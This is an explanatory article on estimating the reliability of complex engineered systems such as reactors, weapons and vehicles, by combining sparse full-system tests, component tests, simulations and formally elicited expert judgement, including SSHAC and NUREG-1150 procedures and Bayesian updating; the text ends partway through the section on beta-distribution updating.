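# Using expert judgement with tests and simulations to assess the reliability of complex engineered systems

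## Why full-system tests alone cannot establish the reliability of a complex system

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require of it, under stated conditions, for a stated time or on a stated demand. Engineers want to know this probability before they launch a spacecraft, license a reactor or send a new vehicle into service. For a cheap product such as a light bulb, they can run a few thousand copies and count the failures. For a spacecraft or a nuclear weapon, they never have enough complete copies to do this, or are not allowed to run them at all. They therefore combine the few available full-system tests (tests of the complete system under conditions like those of real use) with component tests (tests of one part or subsystem on its own), computer simulations and expert judgement to estimate one probability and its uncertainty. The expert judgement usually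 comes from elicitation, a planned procedure for obtaining a judgement, its uncertainty and the reasons behind it. These methods belong to statistics, reliability engineering and risk analysis, and much of the early work concerned nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons.

A definition of reliability includes the conditions of use as well as a probability. The National Academies' *Combining Information in Practice*, which deals with the US Army's tests of its Stryker armoured vehicle, gives the usual textbook definition as the probability of surviving a given mission time under specified conditions. A practical definition would also describe the conditions that the vehicle really meets, which are messier. The "time" may be measured in miles for a vehicle or rounds fired for a gun.

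### Whose probability it is

A reliability of 0.99 can mean two different things. On the relative-frequency view, it is a physical fact about a long series of similar trials, in which about 99 of every 100 launches succeed. On the personal (or subjective) view, it is one person's degree of belief at a particular time, given what that person knows. The person's willingness to bet is a way to measure that belief. Someone whose probability of success is 0.99 regards 99 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the launch succeeds.

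*Testing the Untestable*, a paper by Bement, Booker and colleagues from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory in the US, argues for the personal view of probability in reliability work. It expresses reliability as $P_\tau(E; H)$, the probability at time $\tau$ that the system accomplishes its mission (event $E$), given the background information $H$. $H$ includes everything known at that time, from design specifications and physical models to test records and specialists' opinions. The frequency view omits $\tau$ and $H$ and uses only hard data on actual events.

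One objection to the frequency view of probability is that it needs a long series of repeated trials but does not specify how similar they must be. Trials identical in every respect would always have the same outcome, so some difference must be allowed, and the theory does not define how much. A one-off space vehicle has no such series, and a failure rate of one in a billion can hardly have come from a billion identical trials.

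The personal view of probability has its own problems, which Bement and colleagues set out fairly. Two engineers with the same information may state different probabilities, and under the theory neither is wrong. Psychologists have also found that the probabilities people state often break the rules of probability. Bement and colleagues reply that the theory is about how people should reason, not how they do. That is a reasonable reply to the psychologists, but it does not help a regulator who gets different probabilities from two competent engineers. Many of the later methods for eliciting and scoring expert opinion exist to deal with this problem. Bement and colleagues also suggest that formally using all the available knowledge might have exposed the booster problem before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost, but they give no calculation, so this is a conjecture made in hindsight.

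The frequency view still dominated government standards, warranties and contracts when they wrote. It is attractive because it requires only tests, but the number needed is a problem.

### How many tests without a failure

Suppose that every test is an independent trial with the same chance $R$ of success. The chance that $n$ tests in a row all succeed is then $R^n$. If the true reliability is $R$ or worse, a clean run of $n$ tests has at most that chance of happening. An engineer who wants to claim reliability $R$ with confidence $C$ therefore makes $n$ large enough for the chance to drop to $1-C$:

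$$R^n = 1 - C \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

and rounds up. At 95% confidence the numerator is $\ln 0.05 = -2.996$, which gives:

| Reliability to show | Result of the formula | Tests needed, with no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 58.4 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 298.1 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,994.2 | 2,995 |

For reliabilities near one, $\ln R$ is close to $-(1-R)$, so the number of tests needed is roughly three divided by the failure probability. Each additional nine in the reliability, such as going from 0.99 to 0.999, requires ten times as many tests.

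A test plan with 95% confidence lets an inadequate system through at most one time in twenty. This does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. The same results can also support many combinations of reliability and confidence. *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items* (Benedict, 1968), a Jet Propulsion Laboratory report, shows that five tests without a failure support 99% reliability at 5% confidence, 80% at 67%, or 50% at 97%. They do not show that failure is impossible. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the classic warning on this point to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and notes that the simplest estimate, failures divided by trials, gives every failure not yet seen a probability of zero.

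The test counts in the table are also minimums, because they allow no failures. Allowing one failure raises the count from 59 to 93, or from 299 to 473. Even a system that is better than required will often fail such a test. If its true failure probability is half of what the requirement permits, it has only about a 22% chance of a run without failures. The National Academies panel on the Stryker made the same point using miles driven. To show at 95% confidence that the vehicle averages 10,000 miles between failures, the Army would have to drive three vehicles 10,000 miles each without any failure, assuming a constant failure rate. A vehicle that averages 15,000 miles would pass with probability 0.135, and one that averages 30,000 with probability 0.368. A vehicle therefore has a reasonable chance of passing only if it exceeds the requirement by a wide margin, or if the tester runs many more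 miles and allows some failures.

Small stocks need somewhat fewer tests, but the tests take up a larger share of the stock. *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability* (Darby, 2010), a Sandia National Laboratories report, gives the number of tests needed to show 95% reliability at 90% confidence: 45 for a very large population, 37 for a population of 100, and 18 for a population of 20. If the tests destroy the items, they also show less about the items that remain. Suppose 37 weapons out of 100 are tested and none is defective. We can then be 90% confident that the original 100 contained no more than five defective weapons. But all five could be among the 63 that remain, so the reliability shown for those 63 is only a little over 92%.

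All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use. The National Academies' *Current Research in Reliability Modeling and Inference* reports that participants in a workshop on defence systems stressed that the same system can show very different reliability in development and operational tests. In development tests, operators know the system well and control the conditions, whereas operational tests involve ordinary crews and unscripted action. Even three thousand runs without a failure on a test stand would establish the system's reliability only under test-stand conditions.

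### Why the numbers are out of reach

Cost is the most common obstacle. Benedict calculated that qualifying a single explosive cartridge for a spacecraft to 99.9% reliability, with only 70% confidence, would use up about 1,200 samples for each type of destructive test. He called this "economically prohibitive" in many cases. One operational test of a complete military system can cost many millions of dollars, according to the National Academies' *Prerequisites for Combining Information*.

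Other systems exist in one copy or are the first of their kind, such as a crewed vehicle for Mars, so no budget could provide a sample to test. Law and policy rule out some tests as well. The United States stopped testing its nuclear weapons underground in the early 1990s. Bement and colleagues list test-ban treaties among the constraints that make the traditional approach unworkable.

Full-system tests also lose value as a system ages, because each test measures the system only as it was on that day. The Sandia Lab News' *Stockpile surveillance program overview* describes how the laboratory dealt with this in the early 2000s, when its nuclear weapons were 15 to 40 years old. Each year it drew 11 weapons at random from each of nine types and checked them without a nuclear explosion. If 10% of a type had a defect, there was a 90% chance of finding a defective weapon within two years. This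 follows from the zero-failure formula, by which 22 tests without a failure give 90% confidence of 90% reliability. By the same arithmetic, a defect in 1% of the weapons would have only about a 20% chance of being found in two years. Such sampling is therefore poor at catching rare defects, and it has to continue indefinitely because the weapons keep ageing. According to BYU News, the Brigham Young University researcher Reese and his coauthors estimated in a statistical study that halving the inspections would lower confidence in the weapons' reliability from 95% to 80% within seven years.

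### The evidence that remains

Los Alamos has to certify ageing weapons without firing them. According to the National Academies panel, it could still draw on historical tests, subsystem tests, simulations and expert judgement. Engineers assessing most other complex systems have much the same kinds of evidence.

- Full-system tests, few or old, are the only direct evidence that all the parts work together, but a handful cannot separate a reliability of 0.9 from one of 0.999, and old ones describe a younger system.
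- Component tests can be numerous, and engineers can push parts until they break, but such tests miss failures that arise where parts meet, and an identical part can affect reliability quite differently in another system.
- Simulations let analysts study conditions that no test has reached, but they leave out whatever physics the modellers left out, and only comparison with experiment shows how large the error is.
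- Expert judgement can fill gaps where there are no data at all, including the question of which data are relevant, but experts tend to understate their uncertainty and may lean towards the answer that their organisation wants.

None of these kinds of evidence can simply be counted as extra tests. The National Academies panel calls it "a serious mistake" to add simulated runs to real ones to enlarge the sample. A thousand runs of a flawed program all repeat the same flaw. The assessment has to include the uncertainty in each kind of evidence, and that uncertainty is of two sorts.

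### Variation and ignorance

Aleatory uncertainty is the variation from unit to unit or use to use that remains however much anyone knows. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more evidence could reduce it. In 2009, a National Research Council committee reviewed the weapons laboratories' use of quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), which compares the distance between expected performance and a failure threshold with the uncertainty in both. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, from that review, explains the two kinds of uncertainty with two invented cases.

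An analyst would report 90% reliability in two different cases. In the first, the designers know the physics very well but the factory works to loose tolerances, so the devices differ, and analysis and testing indicate that 90% of them work. In the second, the factory makes practically identical devices, so either all of them work or none does. The properties of the materials are uncertain, and the design works for 90% of the realistic values and fails for the other 10%.

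If a system has two devices and needs only one to work, the variable devices raise its chance of success to 99%, because they fail independently and both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1. With the uniform devices the chance stays at 90%, however many are added, because they all work or all fail together.

The remedies also differ. The variable devices need a better factory, and better knowledge of the materials would not help them. A better factory would not help the uniform devices, but a single realistic full-system test would nearly settle whether they work. A purchaser told only "90%" cannot tell which of these to pay for.

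The committee suggests reporting such results as a "probability of frequency", a phrase it took from risk assessment. For the variable devices, analysts are almost certain that the frequency of success is 0.9. For the uniform ones, they assign a probability of 0.9 to a frequency of one and 0.1 to a frequency of zero. This does much to settle the dispute over what probability means, because it uses frequency to describe the devices and degree of belief to describe what the analysts know about that frequency. Real systems have both kinds of uncertainty at once, and the committee concedes that analysts often find them hard to separate.

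### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' theorem is the usual tool for revising a degree of belief with new data. The prior is the probability distribution someone holds over the possible values of the reliability before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each of those values. Weighting the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, the distribution held after seeing the data.

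Benedict illustrated this with a very large number of imaginary production lots, in which every reliability from zero to one is equally common. Eight items from each lot are tested, and any lot with a failure is discarded. A lot with 99% reliability has about a 92% chance of passing, and a lot with 50% reliability has about a 1 in 256 chance. Only one lot in nine passes. The lots that pass have an average reliability of 90%, and about 61% of them have a failure rate of one in ten or less. The original mixture of lots is the prior, a lot's chance of passing is the likelihood, and the mixture that passes is the posterior.

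Benedict's algebra shows that a prior treating every reliability as equally likely is worth exactly one extra successful test, so showing 0.999 at 95% takes 2,994 tests instead of 2,995. Any substantial reduction in testing has to come from information in the prior, such as component data, experience with similar designs, or the judgement of people who know the system. If engineers have good grounds to think that nearly all such devices are better than 95% reliable, eight tests without failure give them a far more favourable posterior than Benedict's. If their grounds are bad, the posterior is wrong by about as much, and eight tests will not reveal the error. With thousands of tests, the prior would have little effect and would not be needed.

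### From reactor accidents to untestable weapons

Engineers long resisted putting numbers on rare failures. When the US Atomic Energy Commission prepared a report on reactor accidents in the 1950s, some experts refused to give a probability because doing so would lend credit to the idea that anyone could produce one. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a short history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over reactor regulation in 1975, describes several failed attempts. In 1953, a statistician at General Electric, which ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, proposed combining the probabilities of all the small malfunctions that lead up to a disaster. The company admitted in 1964 that it had not managed this, partly because its statisticians understood too little about reactors and its engineers too little about statistics. A contractor then estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident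 at between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-16}$ a year, the lower figure being equivalent to one accident in about 700,000 times the age of the universe.

The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) was the first full assessment of reactor accident risk that regulators could use. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of more than fifty people from 1972, and the final report came out in October 1975. The team used fault trees, diagrams that trace a system failure back through "and" and "or" gates to the failures of single pumps, valves and switches. They estimated the risk from component data and logic because nobody could operate reactors until enough of them melted down to measure it directly.

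The team acknowledged that its data were rough. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data* (1975), an appendix to the study, gives each failure rate as a range with a probability distribution over it, and treats accuracy to about a factor of ten as sufficient for the purpose. This standard allowed the team to use a great deal of uncertain data that a conventional reliability analysis would have had to reject.

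In 1977, after complaints from Congress, the Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in September 1978. The group judged fault trees with adequate data to be the best tool available, and the study to be the most complete single picture of reactor accident probabilities. But it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and it found the error bounds "greatly understated". It blamed thin data, doubtful statistical procedures and the team's inability to quantify common-cause failures, in which one fault, such as a maintenance error, disables several parts the analysts had treated as independent. It criticised the Executive Summary most strongly, for making the results look more certain than they were.

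The Commission accepted the findings in a policy statement of January 1979, which its staff counsel Stephen Lewis (1979) sent to the licensing boards. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said that it no longer regarded the study's figure for the overall risk as reliable, but it supported wider use of the method. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant, a type of accident that the study had found to matter much more than people had thought. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits the accident with restoring the study's reputation. The accident supported the study's account of how reactors fail, but a single event provided very little evidence about the disputed figure for the overall risk.

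The weapons laboratories faced a harsher form of the problem in the 1990s, after underground nuclear tests stopped. Statisticians at Los Alamos were already working on expert opinion by then, and Meyer and Booker had published a practical guide to eliciting it in 1991. By 1999 their group had PREDICT, a method for combining all available information on a product and updating the result as new data arrive. *Testing the Untestable*, which supplied the philosophical argument, dates the shift from the frequency view of probability towards the personal one to the Reactor Safety Study. It also makes clear that expert testimony does not remove the need for hard data where they can be obtained. *Reliability* (Keller-McNulty, Wilson and Anderson-Cook, 2006), the introduction to a special issue of *Statistical Science*, claims that progress in the field depends on combining experiments, simulations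 and expert knowledge, and proposes a new name for the subject, "integrated system assessment".

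## Eliciting a judgement and recording how it was reached

When a system has had few full-system tests, its prior often rests on engineers' beliefs. *PREDICT* (Booker, Bement and colleagues, 2000) treats these beliefs as data. Like a measurement, a judgement depends on how it was collected, holds only under certain conditions and has an uncertainty. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (Bedford, Quigley and Walls, 2006) reports psychologists' finding that simply asking someone for a probability does not produce an accurate one.

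### The steps of an elicitation

Statisticians at Los Alamos developed PREDICT (Performance and Reliability Evaluation with Diverse Information Combination and Tracking) with Delphi Automotive Systems, a car-parts maker. Delphi's engineers used to build and test prototypes of a fuel system, but the results could arrive too late to correct the design before production began. Like Los Alamos, Delphi wanted a reliability estimate drawn from what its engineers already knew. The elicitation steps condense the procedure in Meyer and Booker's *Eliciting and Analyzing Expert Judgment*.

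The analysts first check that elicitation is feasible, which includes asking whether the experts can think aloud. They also check whether the experts think in probabilities. An engineer who says that a component "will not work very well" when it gets too hot has useful knowledge but has not expressed it as a probability. For such experts, the Los Alamos group used fuzzy logic, which gives each temperature a degree of membership in the category "too hot", and then used Bayes' theorem to convert the result into probabilities.

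Next the analysts define the performance measure. In the car example, designers count incidents per thousand vehicles, while manufacturing staff count defective parts per million. The analysts let each group answer in its own unit and convert the answers later. They also fix the times that matter: one year, three years and 100,000 miles. McNulty, Wilson and Keller-McNulty (2000) start even earlier in a companion paper from Los Alamos, *Information Integration Technology*, with the decision the estimate has to support. They observe that analysts often skip this step in their hurry to collect data, and that attempts to talk to engineers in statistical jargon are "destined to fail".

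The experts then help to draw the system's structure. The drawing includes manufacturing steps, such as assembly and leak tests, as well as parts, because a faulty step can disable a sound design. If the system needs every part and every step to work, and they fail independently, its reliability is the product of theirs:

$$R(t) = \prod_j R_j(t) \cdot \prod_k R^*_k(t), \qquad R_j(t) = e^{-(\lambda_j t)^{\beta_j}}$$

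Here $j$ indexes the parts and $k$ the manufacturing steps. The second formula is the Weibull model, in which $\lambda$ sets how often failures occur and $\beta$ sets whether they become more or less frequent with age. Delphi's engineers accepted it partly because they already thought of failures in those terms. They took $\beta$ from warranty records of earlier, similar systems and could adjust it, so $\lambda$ was the main parameter left to elicit. They also listed the failure modes of each part and step, and estimated the share of failures that each mode would cause.

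The analysts rely on an "advisor expert" to help them choose and motivate the experts. The advisor is an insider who explains how the group works and helps the analysts gain access to it. With the advisor's help, they look for people with relevant publications and different affiliations who have time to take part. They also ask the advisor what would attract colleagues, what would put them off, and who should send the invitation.

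Wang (2006), in *Comment*, a response to Bedford and colleagues, considers drafting the questions the most difficult part of collecting subjective data. One useful rule, which Bedford and colleagues take from the theory of subjective probability, is to ask only about things that somebody could observe. For example, an engineer can picture a thousand cars and guess how many will be returned, whereas a failure rate is a model parameter that nobody can observe. The analysts pilot the questions on the advisor and a few of the experts, who think aloud while answering, to catch misreadings before the real sessions.

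In the sessions, the experts give a best, a most likely and a worst value, along with their reasons and assumptions. The analysts turn the values into probability distributions, and the experts check that these match what they meant. A computer then draws thousands of random values from the distributions for all the parts and steps to produce a distribution for the reliability of the whole system. The engineers can revise this result as test data arrive.

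### Judgement before the first number

Analysts use expert judgement well before anyone states a probability. According to Booker and colleagues, they use it when they choose a statistical method, make modelling assumptions, choose a distribution and decide which data sets are relevant. Analysts make these choices in every reliability study, even when they claim to use only hard data, and they often do not record them.

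The list of failure modes matters most, because leaving a mode out in effect gives it a probability of zero. Engineers have two standard ways of drawing up the list. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they ask how each part could fail and what would follow. Alternatively, they draw a fault tree, as the Reactor Safety Study did. Bedford and colleagues point out that a fault tree can represent a failure with several causes, which the part-by-part method cannot. They also describe REMM, a framework similar to PREDICT, in which interviewers ask engineers what worries them about the changes in technology, process and use since the previous design. These questions direct attention to where old experience is least reliable.

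Declaring data relevant is a similar act. A failure record from an earlier model reflects that model's design, manufacture, use and maintenance. If any of these has changed, somebody has to judge how far the record still applies. Bedford and colleagues warn that an analyst who uses a long record of the old system directly as the prior will be so sure of the old failure rate that the few tests of the new system will hardly shift the estimate. They recommend eliciting the expected effect of the change instead.

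### Decision-maker, expert and analyst

Bedford and colleagues separate three roles. The decision-maker is responsible for the problem and approves the decision. The expert knows the subject and assesses the uncertain quantities. The analyst chooses the experts and the questions and decides how to combine the answers. At a firm like Delphi, a programme manager might decide whether to pay for prototypes, the fuel-system engineers would estimate the failures, and a statistician would run the elicitation.

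Separating the roles of manager, expert and analyst guards against two problems. First, a manager who wants a particular result and also supplies the estimates has a conflict of interest, since manufacturers and their customers may use the same reliability data to argue opposite sides of a negotiation. Second, the analyst can act as an unacknowledged expert. In some Bayesian methods, the analyst supplies his own prior and decides how biased each expert is and how closely the experts' errors agree. Bedford and colleagues note that it is unclear how he could do this without knowing more about the subject than the experts.

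### Biases and what counters them

The procedure exists largely to reduce predictable errors. Bedford and colleagues review four kinds of bias but give no specific remedy for each. Most of the remedies below come from Booker and colleagues and from *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide to using experts to assess earthquake risk at nuclear sites.

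Motivational bias arises when experts have an interest in a particular answer; a designer, for example, may want the new pump to look good. The main remedies are to avoid using the decision-maker as an expert, draw experts from several organisations and record conflicts of interest. Booker and colleagues also have the analysts consider whether estimates should be anonymous.

Cognitive bias, in the narrow sense that Bedford and colleagues use, arises when an expert builds an answer from several calculations that do not fit together. For example, an expert may give a system of ten essential parts a higher reliability than the weakest of them. The analyst can catch this by working out what the separate answers imply and showing the result to the expert. (The NRC uses "cognitive bias" more broadly, for all the unintended errors in this section.)

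Anchoring means starting from an earlier figure and adjusting it too little. In earthquake studies, early calculations of ground shaking can become anchors. The NRC therefore suggests that analysts divide these early results by a reference value, so that the experts can see which assumptions matter without seeing the actual level of shaking.

Availability bias makes memorable events seem more probable than they are. An engineer who spent a year on a notorious valve recall may overestimate how likely valves are to fail. To counter this, the analyst can ask for the technical reasons behind a preference, give every expert the same full set of data, and invite the supporters of rival explanations to make their case.

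Experts also tend to state ranges that are too narrow. The analyst can ask them how the true value could fall outside the range, and other experts can challenge the range. PREDICT also corrects the ranges afterwards, by assuming that the true value will sometimes fall outside them.

The NRC maintains that the most effective remedy for unintended bias is to make experts aware of it. That seems optimistic when the bias is a tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. Bedford and colleagues cite the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who named four conditions for improving judgement: plenty of practice on similar tasks, clear outcomes, feedback on the particular task, and an admission that one needs to learn. They add that these conditions are often not met. A weather forecaster can meet all four within a few months, but someone who estimates the chance of a rare reactor accident will hardly ever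 see the outcome.

### Turning three numbers into a distribution

Booker and colleagues give an example of converting experts' estimates of incident rates into reliabilities. For one component, the experts' best, most likely and worst estimates are 0.05, 1.0 and 15.0 incidents per thousand vehicles in the first year. The most likely estimate corresponds to a one-year reliability of 0.999 and the worst to 0.985.

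The experts chose a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values and can have a long upper tail. Its density for a failure rate $\lambda$ is

$$f(\lambda) = \frac{b^a}{\Gamma(a)}\,\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which makes the total probability one. The parameter $a$ acts like a number of imaginary failures and $b$ like the amount of imaginary testing in which they occurred. The analysts took the most likely value as the median, the value that the true rate is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. They took the best and worst values as small tail percentiles rather than as absolute limits.

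With only two parameters, a gamma curve can in general match only two of the three estimates. The paper does not fix the percentiles, but the problem is easy to see if the best value is the 5th percentile and the worst is the 95th:

| Estimates matched | $a$ | $b$ (thousand vehicle-years) | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and most likely | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
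| Most likely and worst | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 15.0 |
| Best and worst | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2.3 | 15.0 |

Each curve misrepresents one of the experts' answers. The first row's curve gives only about a 1 in 5,000 chance that the rate exceeds 15, which the experts had named as a realistic worst case. The second row's curve puts nearly a fifth of the probability below their best case. The third row's curve more than doubles their central estimate.

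If experts insist on a curve that passes through all three points, Booker and colleagues join two gamma curves at one of the estimates. With the join at the median, the first row's curve covers values below 1.0 and the second row's curve covers values above it. The cumulative probability is continuous there, although the density drops by about half. The average of the joined distribution is about 3.5 incidents per thousand vehicles, more than three times the "most likely" value, because the upper tail is long. An analyst who used only the central estimate would make the component look much more reliable than the experts believe it is.

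The result also depends on which percentiles the statistician assigns to the engineers' low and high values. If 0.05 and 15.0 incidents per thousand vehicles were absolute limits, the rate could never fall outside them. If they are the 5th and 95th percentiles, the rate has a one in ten chance of falling outside them and a 1% chance of exceeding 28. If they are the 1st and 99th percentiles, the rate has only a 1% chance of exceeding 15, and its 95th percentile falls to 8.7. The engineers gave the same three numbers in each case, and only the statistician's allowance for overconfidence changed. Booker and colleagues therefore recommend showing experts the effect of such choices before going on.

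The small values of $a$ and $b$ also mean that these estimates carry little weight. The upper curve carries about as much information as a third of a failure in 100 vehicle-years of driving, so a modest amount of service data would outweigh it.

### Reaching a group judgement by discussion

When there are several experts, the analysts have to decide whether to interview them separately or together. In PREDICT, this depends on local practice, and in the car example the engineers work in teams and give a consensus. Discussion lets people share evidence and correct misunderstandings, but a senior or forceful member can also sway the others, and the agreed range may then hide disagreement.

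Most procedures therefore collect individual judgements before any discussion. *The use of probability elicitation in the high-level nuclear waste regulation program* describes a trial in which analysts interviewed five climatologists about the future climate near Yucca Mountain, Nevada, a proposed site for nuclear waste. Each climatologist gave a full probability distribution for every climate variable at seven future times before the analysts held a group session.

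The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, developed by the statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan, requires each expert to write down a private judgement before the group discussion. The facilitator, who runs the session, displays their distributions side by side, and the experts discuss why they differ. They then agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the whole discussion. Because the group describes that observer's view, a dissenting expert can accept the result without giving up their own opinion.

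In the Delphi method, experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over several rounds. Anonymity removes the pressure to defer to rank, but it also prevents experts from questioning each other directly. Analysts can instead average the experts' individual distributions without seeking agreement, using equal weights or weights based on performance.

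### The reactor risk study of 1990

Expert panels became a formal part of reactor risk assessment in the NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), better known as NUREG-1150, which estimated the risk of severe accidents at five American nuclear plants. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* traces the study's procedure to the Lewis group's criticisms of the Reactor Safety Study and to those made by a committee under Herbert Kouts that reviewed a draft of NUREG-1150 in 1987.

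The staff did not have the resources to elicit every quantity, so they used expert panels only for those that were very uncertain, mattered to the total risk and had no widely accepted data or analysis. One panel assessed how much radioactive material would escape when molten fuel attacked the concrete under the reactor. Project staff or specialists at the national laboratories supplied the distributions for less important quantities, and many of the distributions for accident sequence frequencies came from plant records.

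For each panel, the staff chose experts with differing views, selected the issues and wrote a statement of each. They trained the experts in stating probabilities and in recognising biases. The experts then prepared their own analyses, using computer codes, experiments, past accidents or whatever else they thought suitable, and presented them to one another. The analysts elicited the experts' distributions only after this discussion. They combined the answers and sent each expert a written summary to check.

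A sampling program then repeatedly drew values from all the distributions and ran them through the risk calculation, producing ranges for the frequency of core damage and the harm that would follow. The NRC stated that these ranges were subjective because so many of the inputs were. This description is correct, and more candid than the one in the summary of the Reactor Safety Study.

### SSHAC

In the 1980s, two large studies used experts to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States, and their results differed significantly. The NRC, the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry's research institute set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how such studies should use experts. It reported in 1997. The 2018 guidelines are the latest version of its procedure and draw on about twenty years of use. Earthquake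 hazard gives the frequency of the shaking that a plant has to survive, not the plant's reliability.

A SSHAC study has five essential features: defined roles, an objective evaluation of all relevant data and models, integration of the results into one model that includes the uncertainty, full documentation, and peer review throughout. The goal is to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is the distribution's upper and lower limits.

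The NRC distinguishes between the roles an expert can take. A resource expert presents a data set, and a proponent expert argues for a particular model. The members of the technical integration team are evaluators, who must assess every model impartially, including their own. The team usually expresses its conclusions as a logic tree, in which each branch is an alternative model or value with a weight. The NRC warns against adding branches that nobody can defend, at a token weight, just to look inclusive.

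The peer reviewers follow the work from the project plan to the final report. They judge whether the team considered all the relevant evidence and justified its choices, but they need not agree with the model. When they are satisfied, they say so in a closure letter. The NRC requires this continuous review because if the panel finds a serious omission only at the end, the team may have to repeat almost the whole study.

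The four study levels share these features and differ in effort:

| Level | Who makes the assessment | Contact with other experts | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One small team | Review of the literature | At least two reviewers |
| 2 | One or more small teams | Interviews with outside experts, and trial calculations | At least two reviewers, who also comment on the preliminary models |
| 3 | Teams of five or more, which produce one joint logic tree | Three workshops and at least four formal working meetings | Ideally five reviewers, who attend the workshops and question the preliminary models |
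| 4 | Separate experts or expert teams, each with its own logic tree | As level 3, plus interviews by a facilitator | As level 3 |

In a level 3 SSHAC study, the first workshop covers the available data and the most important issues. At the second workshop, supporters of rival models defend them before the team. At the last, the reviewers question the team's preliminary models. The NRC contrasts this process, in which the experts learn during the study, with classical elicitation, in which they are expected to arrive with their answers already formed.

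The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can show that a study has captured the full range of defensible views, and that the study would be unnecessary if such a test existed. Confidence therefore has to come from the procedure itself and from the reviewers' endorsement. The NRC calls this confidence "regulatory assurance" and expects more of it from levels 3 and 4, but greater confidence is not direct evidence of greater accuracy.

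### What the record has to contain

An undocumented judgement cannot be checked or repaired. If a test later contradicts it, nobody can tell whether the expert misunderstood the question, relied on a faulty data set or was right about a different design. Taken together, the procedures of Booker and colleagues and of the NRC call for a record of:

- the experts' qualifications and affiliations, and any conflicts of interest;
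- the exact wording of the questions, since a change of wording can change the answer;
- the data, models and assumptions that each expert used, and the conditions under which the answer holds;
- the reasons for each answer and for rejecting the alternatives;
- every step that the analysts took afterwards, such as unit conversions, choice of distribution, tail percentiles and weights;
- the individual answers as well as the combined one, so that dissent stays visible;
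- the date, and each later revision with the evidence that prompted it.

According to the NRC, the reports on the NUREG-1150 panels had a section on each issue that defined it, summarised every expert's reasoning, described how the staff had combined the distributions, gave the result, and reproduced the individual summaries that the experts had reviewed. A reader could therefore see whether a wide final distribution came from experts who were all unsure or from confident experts who disagreed. The SSHAC standard goes further and requires enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the calculation.

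Los Alamos kept its records in a "knowledge system", an electronic archive in which users could trace an estimate back to the judgements and data behind it. If a supplier changes, for example, an engineer can find every judgement that assumed the old one so that it can be revised. SSHAC also has a procedure for revision. When new evidence appears, a team carries out a level 1 study and compares its results with those of the existing study. It then recommends keeping, correcting, revising or replacing the existing study, or adapting a regional study to a single site.

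However, the NRC advises teams not to document preliminary models in detail, because people who have spent weeks defending a model on paper become reluctant to change it.

### Cost and dependence on the facilitator

People often object that these procedures cost too much. Bedford and colleagues accept that having separate decision-makers, experts and analysts is a burden, and that the full arrangement may not suit every private company. In SSHAC studies, the time and money required increase most between levels 2 and 3, and a project manager at levels 3 and 4 has to spend at least half of their working time on the study.

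The usual reply to concerns about cost is to match the effort to the stakes. The four SSHAC levels do this, and NUREG-1150 used expert panels for only a limited set of issues. Idaho National Laboratory wrote a shortened procedure for the NRC's routine assessments of equipment faults and human errors, which had previously relied on informal opinions. The NRC also argues that a thorough study stays usable for longer and is easier to defend. For a carmaker, the relevant comparison is with the price of a recall. These arguments are convincing for a reactor or a fuel system with a few doubtful parts, but much less so for a small product with hundreds of parts, whose engineers will keep making quick estimates whatever the guidance recommends.

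It is harder to address the way results depend on the person who runs the elicitation. The facilitator chooses whom to press and when to stop, and Booker and colleagues list the elicitor's influence among the things that can distort an answer. The gamma example shows that the analyst's technical choices can nearly double the upper end of a range. The NRC considers the facilitator's role pivotal at SSHAC level 4.

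Doing without a trained elicitor does not solve the problem. The consultants Pickard, Lowe and Garrick reviewed earlier uses of expert opinion for the NRC and found that most relied on the experts' common sense, which was "not always an adequate guide". An informal estimate also depends on whoever asked for it, but there is no record of that person's influence. Pilot questions, review by the experts and continuous peer review make the facilitator's influence visible and sometimes correct it. However, reviewers can only judge whether the reasons are sound. Checking whether the numbers are accurate requires comparing the experts' answers with known ones.

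## Combining expert judgement with component and system tests

Elicitation gives engineers a probability distribution for the reliability of each part. They use Bayes' theorem to update these distributions with test results, then combine them according to the system's structure to get a distribution for the whole system. The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a single part that either passes or fails each test.

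### Updating the estimate for one part

Statisticians usually express a belief about a reliability $R$ as a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes. It has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and its density is proportional to $R^{a-1}(1-R)^{b-1}$. If $s$ items pass and $f$ fail, the likelihood is proportional to $R^s(1-R)^f$. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is another beta distribution:

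$$\text{Beta}(a,\,b)\ \longrightarrow\ \text{Beta}(a+s,\ b+f)$$

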